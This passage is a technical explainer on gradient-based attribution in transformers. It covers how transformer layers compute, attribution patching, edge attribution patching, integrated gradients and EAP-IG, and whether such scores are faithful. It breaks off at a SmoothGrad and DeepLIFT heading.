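# Gradient-based attribution for transformers: computing it, correcting it with GIM, and testing whether it is faithful

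## What an attribution claims about a transformer

Gradient-based attribution methods aim to explain why a neural network gave a particular output. They assign each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, a number called its attribution, which represents how much that part contributed to the output. Computing attributions from gradients, the derivatives also used to train the network, takes little compute because one backward pass gives a score for every part. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, contain operations in which the parts affect one another, and this makes attributions from plain gradients inaccurate. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, proposed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a change to the backward pass meant to correct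 this problem.

What such a score asserts, and how anyone could find out that it is wrong, depends on what a transformer computes.

### One position through one layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. Take this prompt:

*The kettle is blue. Is the kettle red? Answer:*

A competent model continues with "no". It produces that answer at the last position, the colon, so we follow that position. The details below are for the Llama models, as described in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026). Llama's design has strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

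An embedding table turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. This vector is the start of the position's residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use for the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added to it so far. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Both work the same way from the outside. The block takes the current stream *h*, normalizes it, computes some function *F* of it, and adds the result back:

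h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Information therefore stays in the stream unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

**Normalization.** RMSNorm rescales the vector to a fixed length: RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖. (It then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale, which one can fold into the next weight matrix.) Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean first. Both divide by a number that depends on the whole vector, so if one earlier component adds something large to the stream, everything else shrinks in proportion in the normalized output.

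**Attention.** An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn the normalized vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. Write *Q* for the query at the position of interest, and *K* and *V* for the keys and values of all positions up to and including it. The head then computes

a = QKᵀ
s = softmax(a)
o = sV

Each entry of *a* is an attention score that measures how well the key at one position matches the query. The softmax converts these scores into attention weights, s_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k), which are positive and sum to one. The output *o* is the average of the value vectors, weighted by *s*. Llama also divides the scores by the square root of the head's dimension and rotates queries and keys to encode word order, but neither step matters much for what follows.

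The difference between scores and weights matters because changing one score changes all the weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 3 changes the weights to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the second and third weights fall by more than half even though their scores are the same.

Another matrix maps each head's output back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the sum over heads to the stream. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so for the kettle prompt, some heads have to carry information about the two colours, or the fact that they differ, to the colon.

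**Gated MLP.** The feed-forward block handles each position separately. With *h* now standing for the normalized vector, it computes

MLP(h) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)) is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One factor acts as a gate on the other. Both factors come from the same *h*, so a change in *h* moves both of them.

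**Logits.** After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token. An attribution explains a single number, the target score *z*. For a yes-or-no prompt, a natural choice for *z* is the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes".

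The normalization, the softmax and the products are the operations at which GIM changes the backward pass.

### Gradients and the backward pass

A gradient is a local rate of change. Suppose *u* = 2*x*, *z* = *u*² and *x* = 1.5. The forward pass computes *u* = 3 and then *z* = 9. The backward pass works from *z* back to *x*. The derivative of *z* with respect to *u* is 6 at *u* = 3, and the derivative of *u* with respect to *x* is 2. By the chain rule, the derivative of *z* with respect to *x* is their product, 12. Increasing *x* by 0.01 therefore raises *z* by about 0.12.

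Backpropagation applies this calculation to a whole network. It works from the target score back to the input, multiplying local derivatives. When a quantity feeds several later operations, as everything in the residual stream does, backpropagation adds up the products along all the paths. One backward pass gives the derivative of *z* with respect to every score, weight, activation and embedding in the model. A method that alters the backward pass replaces some of the local derivatives with other numbers, but leaves the forward pass, and therefore the model's answer, unchanged.

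A gradient is local, so it can mispredict the effect of a large change. In the example, setting *x* to zero lowers *z* by 9, but extending the slope of 12 over the distance of 1.5 predicts a fall of 18. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main criticism of gradient attributions. People usually want to know what removing a word would do, which is a large change, whereas a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal one. The two agree only if the model is close to linear over the larger change, and ordinary training does not encourage that.

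### Scores for tokens, scores for components

A token attribution is a list of numbers, one per input token. For the kettle prompt it might look like this (the numbers are invented, with a target score of 4.0 on the full prompt):

| The | kettle | is | blue | . | Is | the | kettle | red | ? | Answer | : |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

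An example on the page for the Python package *GIM* computes one importance score for each token in the prompt "The capital of France is". Interfaces often show these scores as a heat map over the text.

Madsen and colleagues define the attribution of token *i* as the target score on the full input minus the target score with token *i* absent. By this definition, the 1.9 under "blue" is a prediction that the lead of "no" over "yes" should drop from 4.0 to about 2.1 if "blue" is replaced with something neutral, such as the embedding of a blank space. The small negative number under "is" means that removing the word would slightly increase the lead.

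The list doesn't predict the effect of removing two words together, though readers easily assume it does. The model answers "no" because the colours clash. Removing "blue" ends the clash, so removing "red" as well may change little more, and the joint effect could be far smaller than 1.9 plus 1.7. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies, without endorsing it, an assumption behind heat-map explanations that different parts of the input contribute independently. Single-token lists remain the most common form, but some methods score pairs of tokens or phrases, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares these with single-token scores.

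Component attribution estimates how much each part inside the model contributed to the target score. The parts are attention heads, MLP blocks, and the connections between them. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any block splits into the separate outputs of all earlier blocks, and each of those outputs is a connection that can have its own score.

A component's direct contribution to the logits is easy to compute. Ignoring the final normalization, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with one term per component, where each term is what that component adds to the logits directly. But a head in an early layer may affect the logits mostly by changing what later heads attend to, and its direct term doesn't include that effect. Measuring indirect effects requires gradients or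 experiments on the model.

High-scoring components are candidates for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a given behavior. One much-studied task is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A circuit for this task would be a set of heads, MLP blocks and connections that is enough to make "Mary" more probable than "John" when the rest of the model contributes nothing specific to the sentence.

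### Faithful, or only convincing

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg made this distinction because so much work had confused the two, and the kettle table shows how easily that happens. Its high scores are on "blue" and "red", where any reader would expect them. But the table would look just as plausible if the model answered "no" to nearly every question in this format, whatever the colours.

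When Edin and colleagues tested how well their models classified movie reviews, Llama-3.2 1B labelled every review positive. A heat map that highlights "wonderful" in a positive review would look right to a reader, but this model would have called the review positive without the word. The poor accuracy didn't matter for their purposes, because an attribution should describe the mechanism a model has, whether or not it works well.

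Human judgement therefore cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparing explanations with highlights that humans have labelled as correct. They also reject using user performance as a test, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users of that system would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would indicate correct answers, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model works.

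Researchers still confuse plausibility with faithfulness, despite the warning. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three explanation methods on a small sentiment classifier and defined faithfulness as the extent to which highlighted tokens match features that "plausibly influence" the prediction. It judged this by looking at the highlights, and rated a gradient method highly because the method picked out words like "wonderful" and "engaging". That is decent evidence of plausibility but almost none of faithfulness.

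Nobody knows the true contributions inside a trained model. As Sun notes, researchers have to use proxy tests instead, and these rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. Some proxy tests catch only gross failures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes one of these from earlier work on image classifiers: randomly scramble the model's weights and check whether the method's output changes. If it stays the same, the method was not explaining the model.

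A more demanding test treats the attribution as a set of predictions and checks them. Madsen and colleagues require the change that the attribution predicts for an intervention to be within a chosen tolerance of the change the intervention actually causes. The tolerance is needed because a dozen numbers cannot capture everything a model with billions of parameters does to a prompt, so the predicted and actual changes will always differ for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree, and that we should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

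### Ablation

The standard intervention is ablation, which means replacing a token or an activation with a baseline, rerunning the model, and measuring how much the target score changes. For a token, the baseline may be the embedding of a blank space. For an internal activation, it may be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on a counterfactual prompt such as "The kettle is red. Is the kettle red? Answer:". Researchers call this last version activation patching.

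Ablating a single part, such as an input token or a connection inside the model, measures its effect directly, but each part needs its own run of the model. This is slow but possible for the tokens in a passage, which average 1,184 in one question-answering dataset that Edin and colleagues used. It is impractical for the connections inside a large model, which can number in the billions. Gradients estimate all of these effects in one backward pass, and ablation can then check the estimates on a sample or on the top-ranked parts.

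The check also has weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues caution that replacing a part with zeros or random noise can push a model into states it never enters on ordinary text, so that the output reflects the unusual state more than the role of the missing part. Madsen and colleagues go further and count an intervention as valid only if the model was trained on inputs with such gaps. They trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on text with masked tokens partly for this reason. Most language models have not been trained this way, so any choice of baseline for them is something of a compromise.

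The other weak point of ablation is self-repair. When one component is ablated, others sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes even though the component had been contributing to it. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't show that the component was idle.

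## Setting up the question and computing a plain gradient score

The result of an ablation depends on which output we measure, which part we replace and what we put in its place. A gradient score estimates that result, so it depends on the same choices.

### Target score

For the kettle prompt we chose the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes", although the logit of "no" alone would be simpler. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows why a single token's score is often a poor target. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". When Yin and Neubig computed attributions for "barking" alone, the highest score usually went to the word just before the prediction. The word "from" does call for a verb ending in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying".

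Their remedy is a contrastive explanation, which targets the score of the actual next token minus the score of an alternative. If the alternative is "crying", "dog" gets the credit, but if it is "walking", "stop" does, because it makes a nuisance more likely. They also tested this on sentences such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves", where "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores picked out the deciding word more often than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random numbers. However, the researchers used their own grammatical rules to determine which word should decide, so this is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

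*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a more mechanical argument for the logit difference. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream and so, apart from the final normalization, adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on a probability also depends on what the other components add. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probabilities are better, but they flatten out once the correct answer is the model's top choice. A single logit has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Taking the difference between two logits solves that problem and also cancels the effect of components that raise "no" and "yes" equally.

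The choice of metric affects what researchers find. GPT-2 small has two well-known negative name mover heads, which push against the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched heads using a counterfactual prompt. They found both negative heads when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured the probability of the correct name.

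A logit difference can still mislead, because it increases when the correct answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's logit falls. If the difference is −3 on a counterfactual prompt and +3 on the original, a patch that breaks the model so that all logits are equal brings the difference to 0 and appears to restore half the behaviour. It is worth checking the two logits separately before believing such a result.

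Some tasks have more than two possible answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied a model that picks one of ten confidence levels, and used the logit of the chosen level minus the mean logit of the other nine. When an answer spans several tokens, *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the part of interest.

KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the output distribution has moved from the original, does not work with gradients. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unmodified model sits at its minimum. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that every gradient there is zero, so every score is too.

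### Unit

Token scores are useful for questions about the prompt, such as which passage the model relied on. For questions about the model's internals, the scored unit may be a layer, an attention head, a neuron (one entry of an MLP's hidden vector) or an edge (a connection from one component to another).

Smaller units give more detail, but there are many more of them. A 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse units, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, and moving to heads, neurons and edges once the interesting region is clear.

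Studying edges can distinguish mechanisms that look the same at the level of components. For example, head A may affect the output only through head B, or A may write to the output directly while B reads A's result and amplifies it. Patching A and B as whole heads gives the same results in both cases, and only an experiment on the edges shows whether A has a direct connection to the output.

### Baseline

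Zero is the simplest baseline and needs no extra data. But an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. For tokens, Madsen and colleagues object to removing them in ways the model never saw in training, and this objection applies to both zero embeddings and padding tokens.

Models trained to fill in masked words have a token that stands for missing text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) fed a model inputs of one repeated filler token and looked for outputs near zero, a common test of neutrality. At a length of 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for the mask token and 0.69 for the padding token. That favours the mask token, but *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that it did best in some comparisons and consistently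 worse than a zero baseline in others, and chose the zero baseline.

For models without a mask token, Edin and colleagues use the embedding of a blank space, and *DeltaTrace* uses the end-of-text token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text because they can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the content. This is hard to do with Qwen, which uses one token for both padding and end of text. *Jacobian Scopes* also reran its benchmark with padding tokens in place of zeros, and its methods kept their ranking relative to the others on Llama and Qwen. This is reassuring for comparing methods, though the scores on a particular prompt may still change.

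A counterfactual prompt is a more specific baseline than zero. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing an activation with zero removes everything it held, including the landmark, the language, and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest. The same experiment can find where the model represents the language if the counterfactual is the Italian version of the sentence. Activations from a real prompt also tend to keep the model closer to its normal states. But someone has to write the counterfactuals, usually with the same number of tokens so that positions line up.

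This precision also hides the contribution of any token that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Suppose the counterfactual for the kettle prompt only changes "blue" to "red". Every other token has the same embedding in both prompts, so replacing it has no effect. The "red" in the question therefore scores exactly zero, even though the answer depends on it. Measuring its contribution would require a second counterfactual that changes the question.

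### Deriving the score

Let *x* be the vector for the chosen part, *x̃* its baseline, and *z*(*x*) the target score as a function of this part, with everything the part does not affect held fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates *z* near *x* by a straight line:

z(x̃) ≈ z(x) + (x̃ − x) · ∂z/∂x

Rearranging gives

z(x) − z(x̃) ≈ (x − x̃) · ∂z/∂x

The left side is the effect of the ablation, and the right side is the gradient attribution. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The derivative is evaluated at the actual input. A positive score means that the part supports the target.

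As a two-dimensional example, let *x* = (2, 1) and let the gradient be (1, −1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the score is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. With a baseline of (0, 1), it is 2. With (3, 1), it is −1, so a part that supported the target now seems to oppose it. All three scores use the same gradient, so trying several baselines takes almost no extra compute once the backward pass is done. A sign that flips between reasonable baselines is a useful warning.

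Setting *x̃* = 0 leaves

x · ∂z/∂x

which is the method known as gradient times input. It looks as if it has no baseline, but it estimates the effect of replacing an embedding with the zero vector. Edin and colleagues describe their own token attributions as a variant of gradient times input, with the blank-space embedding in place of the implicit zero and a modified backward pass.

An older alternative, the gradient norm, leaves out *x* and sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes it as the model's sensitivity to each token. The norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction. Yin and Neubig excluded it from their user study partly for this reason.

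For tokens, one forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for the entire prompt, since the baseline embedding is an entry in a table. The scores sum to the straight-line prediction for replacing all tokens at once, which may be far from the true change, as it was for *z* = (2*x*)² earlier. *DeltaTrace* changes the backward calculation so that its scores add up to the total change, and integrated gradients achieves the same by averaging gradients along a path.

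### Attribution patching and edge attribution patching

The same formula also works on activations inside the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used it to approximate activation patching, taking the baseline activations from a counterfactual prompt. This requires one forward pass on each prompt to get the two sets of activations, and one backward pass to get the gradients. Each score is then the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two activations.

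Nanda estimated that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching them this way takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and then patch only the important ones position by position.

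Because the approximation is linear, the score of an attention layer is the sum of the scores of its heads. Scores from different layers can't be added this way. A head in layer 7 influences the heads in layer 8, and its score already includes the effect it has through them, so adding their scores would count that effect twice.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, scores every connection. In the notation of Edin and colleagues, the score of the edge from component *i* to a later component *j* is

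I_ij = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂z/∂h_j

where *a_i* is the output of component *i* on the original prompt, *ã_i* is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and *h_j* is the input to component *j*. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every *ã_i*.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every *a_i*.
3. Run one backward pass from the target score *z* and store ∂*z*/∂*h_j* for every component input. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values.
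4. Compute *I_ij* for every pair in which *i* comes before *j*.
5. Average over many prompt pairs, rank the edges, and keep the top *k* as a candidate circuit.

One backward pass is enough, even though there are many more edges than components, because *h_j* is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Adding a small vector to *h_j* has the same effect on *z* whichever component the vector came from, so all edges into *j* share one gradient. That gradient must be taken with respect to only the copy of the residual stream that *j* reads, because a gradient with respect to the whole stream would include effects that bypass *j*.

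According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), activation patching takes on the order of *nk* forward passes for *n* prompt pairs and *k* edges. EAP takes 2*n* forward passes and *n* backward passes, regardless of the number of edges.

Nanda also describes a version that needs no counterfactual prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. This is gradient times input, with attention weights as the inputs. It is easy to run on any text, but it also picks up heads that handle the parts of the task a good counterfactual would hold fixed, such as predicting that the next word is a name.

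### AND and OR

Even if we perfectly estimate the effect of ablating each part on its own, the results can mislead us about how the parts work together. Two small functions show this, both with actual input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

For AND, let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which equals 1, so the score of *x*₁ is (1 − 0)·1 = 1. By symmetry, *x*₂ also scores 1. Each score exactly predicts the effect of setting that input alone to zero, which lowers *f* from 1 to 0. But the scores sum to 2, while setting both inputs to zero lowers *f* by only 1.

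For OR, let *f* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂). The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is 1 − *x*₂, which equals 0, so both scores are 0. They are again exactly right, because setting either input alone to zero leaves *f* at 1. But setting both to zero lowers *f* from 1 to 0, so the scores miss that the two inputs together produce the entire output.

The kettle prompt resembles AND, because the clash needs both colours. A prompt that states twice that the kettle is blue would resemble OR. Removing either statement alone would change little, so a reader of the scores might conclude that the model ignored both.

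Curvature caused the error for (2*x*)², but these two functions are linear in each input separately. Here the error arises because we estimated the effect of changing one input when we wanted the effect of changing two. A more accurate estimate of single ablations would therefore not help.

The point at which we take the gradient does matter. If we take it at (0, 0) and ask what restoring the inputs would do, the two functions swap roles:

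| Function | Gradient at | Score of each input | Effect of changing one | Effect of changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about activation patching. Noising, which puts counterfactual activations into the original run, finds all the parts of an AND, while denoising, which puts original activations into the counterfactual run, finds all the parts of an OR. They expect AND-like structure where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structure where heads back each other up. EAP as described above takes gradients on the original prompt, so it corresponds to noising and misses redundant parts. Nanda's original version took gradients on the counterfactual prompt.

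This limits what checking can achieve. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components with attribution patching, then running activation patching on them from the top down. That catches components whose scores are too high. But a redundant component has a low score, so the check may never reach it, and patching it alone would show no effect even if it did. Nanda regards such misses as much worse than false alarms in a method meant to narrow down a search.

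### Problems in practice

Changing the baseline can greatly change the results in real models. Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They disrupted the subject either by adding random noise to its embeddings or by swapping in another landmark, then restored the MLP activations five layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped landmarks, the peak was barely visible, and across window sizes it was two to five times lower. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally enter, and recommend swapping tokens. These experiments patched activations directly, without a gradient approximation, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of baseline, which changes the question being asked.

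The approximation adds its own errors. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching matched activation patching well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Attribution patching is a linear approximation, so it works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one. The good match for most MLP blocks did not carry over to GPT-2 Large. Using 100 prompt pairs for the same task, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between the two methods for that model's MLP outputs.

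Syed and colleagues checked EAP on a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were roughly twice as large as those effects. The worst overestimates that they examined involved edges from the embeddings. When they moved an embedding activation gradually from its original to its counterfactual value, the target changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. The scores were still useful for ranking edges, since keeping the top-scoring ones recovered manually identified circuits about as well as a much slower search based on patching.

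The sign of a score is easy to lose or misread. Syed and colleagues subtract the original from the counterfactual, the opposite order from Edin and colleagues, so an edge that supports the behaviour gets a negative score. In Syed and colleagues' results, most edges from the name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, scored below zero, and most edges from the negative name movers scored above zero. They then ranked edges by absolute value, which puts the two kinds together. A circuit built from that ranking includes parts that work against the behaviour, and a reader can't tell which they are. Edin and colleagues report two benchmark scores and object to the one that uses absolute values, because it penalises methods for finding negative components.

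Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from canceling when they are averaged across prompts. If a component scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, its average is 0 and it drops out of the ranking, although it mattered on both prompts. Averaging the absolute values gives 2. It seems best to store the signed score for each prompt and use the absolute values only to decide which components to examine.

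Cancellation also happens within a single score. The dot product adds hundreds or thousands of terms, one per embedding dimension, and many have opposite signs. Suppose the positive terms add up to 5.0 and the negative terms to −4.8. The score is 0.2, which would be correct if the model were linear. But if curvature makes the positive sum 5% too large, the score becomes 0.45, more than double. Adding absolute values would avoid the cancellation, but the total, 9.8, would no longer estimate the effect of any ablation.

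Kramár and colleagues found the same weakness in scores that combine several routes through the model. For example, a component may raise the target by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, an error of only 10%, the score falls to 0.01 and the component no longer ranks near the top.

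## Improving the estimate without changing backpropagation

The gradient at one point often gives a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. Several methods keep ordinary backpropagation but run it at more than one point, or multiply the gradient by something other than the distance to the baseline.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Let *x* now stand for all the embeddings of a prompt and *x̃* for all the baseline embeddings, with *x_i* and *x̃_i* for those of token *i*. The attribution of token *i* is

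IG_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x̃ + α(x − x̃)) dα

where *g_i* is the gradient of the target score with respect to *x_i*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For *z* = (2*x*)² at *x* = 1.5, the gradient rises evenly from 0 to 12 along the line. Its average is 6, so the attribution is 6 · 1.5 = 9. This is the true effect of setting *x* to zero, which the gradient at the input overestimated as 18.

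Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input assigns *x* an attribution of 0, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower *f* from 1 to 0. On the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. IG multiplies the average gradient, 1/2, by the input, 2, which gives an attribution of 1.

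Both results are exact because IG satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions of all tokens add up to *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x̃*). Each small step along the line changes *z* by the sum, over all tokens, of the token's gradient times its own step, and adding up these changes gives the total change. If there is only one input, it must receive the whole change.

In practice, a sum over *m* evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

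IG_i ≈ (x_i − x̃_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} g_i(x̃ + (k/m)(x − x̃))

This takes *m* forward and backward passes. With *m* = 5, the points for the flat function are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in output, and adding steps if the two differ. Each token's share can still be wrong when the totals match, because errors in two tokens can cancel.

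### AND and OR again

For the AND function *x*₁*x*₂, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which equals α and averages 1/2. For OR, the derivative is 1 − *x*₂, which equals 1 − α and also averages 1/2. By symmetry, *x*₂ gets the same score as *x*₁ in both functions.

| Function | Gradient score at (1, 1) | IG with 5 steps | Exact IG | Effect of ablating one input | Effect of ablating both |
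|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

IG therefore divides the effect of ablating both inputs between them, rather than estimating the effect of ablating one. This credits the redundant inputs that the plain gradient misses, but the scores no longer distinguish AND from OR.

Each input's score also shrinks as redundancy grows. In an OR of *n* inputs, each input scores 1/*n*. Ten heads that back each other up would score 0.1 each, and could rank too low to be selected even though together they produce the entire output.

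### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied integrated gradients to edges. Their method, EAP-IG, keeps the difference in activations from edge attribution patching and averages the gradient:

I_ij = (a_i − ã_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∂z/∂h_j, with each gradient taken at the embeddings x̃ + (k/m)(x − x̃)

Here *x* and *x̃* are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, so the model runs on *m* blends of the two. With *m* = 1, the only input is the original prompt, and the method is EAP. Using more steps also makes KL divergence usable as a target, because its gradient is generally nonzero on the blends.

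EAP-IG doesn't inherit completeness. The embeddings change evenly along the line, but activations deeper in the model do not, so multiplying their total change by an average gradient gives only an approximation.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues proposed another version, which blends activations instead of embeddings, one block at a time, and recomputes everything after that block. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the two versions EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. The number of passes is proportional to the number of steps for the first, and to the number of steps times the number of layers for the second. With five steps on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the first needs 5 passes and the second at least 60. Hanna and colleagues found that the slower EAP-IG-activations worked about as well as their EAP-IG-inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*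 (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that combined the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. In that entry, a simple mean worked better than a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum.

Five steps is far fewer than the 20 to 300 recommended for IG. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Two steps gave a poor circuit on one task, but everything above two gave similar results, so they chose five to leave a margin. They suggest that so few steps are enough because ranking edges may not require an accurate integral, and because an original prompt and its counterfactual are probably much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

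A simpler variant drops the blends and averages only the gradients at the two ends of the line, the original and counterfactual prompts. EAP-IG beat this variant on only one of six tasks. For AND and OR, the average of the two end gradients is exactly 1/2, the same as the full integral.

### Does EAP-IG treat edges individually?

According to Edin and colleagues, earlier circuit localization methods, including EAP-IG, estimate the effect of perturbing each edge individually, while GIM estimates the effect of perturbing several together. This description of earlier methods is accurate for activation patching and EAP but too strong for EAP-IG-inputs. EAP-IG-inputs scores each edge separately, but it averages the gradient over runs in which every component that differs between the two prompts has moved part of the way to its counterfactual value. If two redundant heads change at the same rate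 as the embeddings and combine like OR, each scores about 1/2, even though perturbing either one alone would have no effect.

The statement fits EAP-IG-activations better. That method interpolates two redundant heads in the same attention block together, so they share the credit. If the heads are in different layers and the later one doesn't depend on the earlier one, it interpolates each while the other keeps its original value, so both score 0.

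Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG's scores with the effects of patching single edges. The correlation was above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than for EAP. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its full ranking of edges agreed less with patching than EAP's did. Even so, the circuits it found were at least as faithful as EAP's. A method that mixes joint effects into its scores might produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak, because most edges have almost no effect and their order is partly noise. Hanna and colleagues themselves point to the top of the ranking, where EAP-IG agreed with patching better than EAP did.

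EAP-IG-inputs still captures interactions only where the counterfactual changes the inputs involved. Suppose a prompt states twice that the kettle is blue and the counterfactual changes only the first statement. The embeddings of the second statement stay the same along the whole interpolation path, so the redundancy remains. GIM is designed to account for interactions in the backward pass, without needing a path that changes all the redundant parts.

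### SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT

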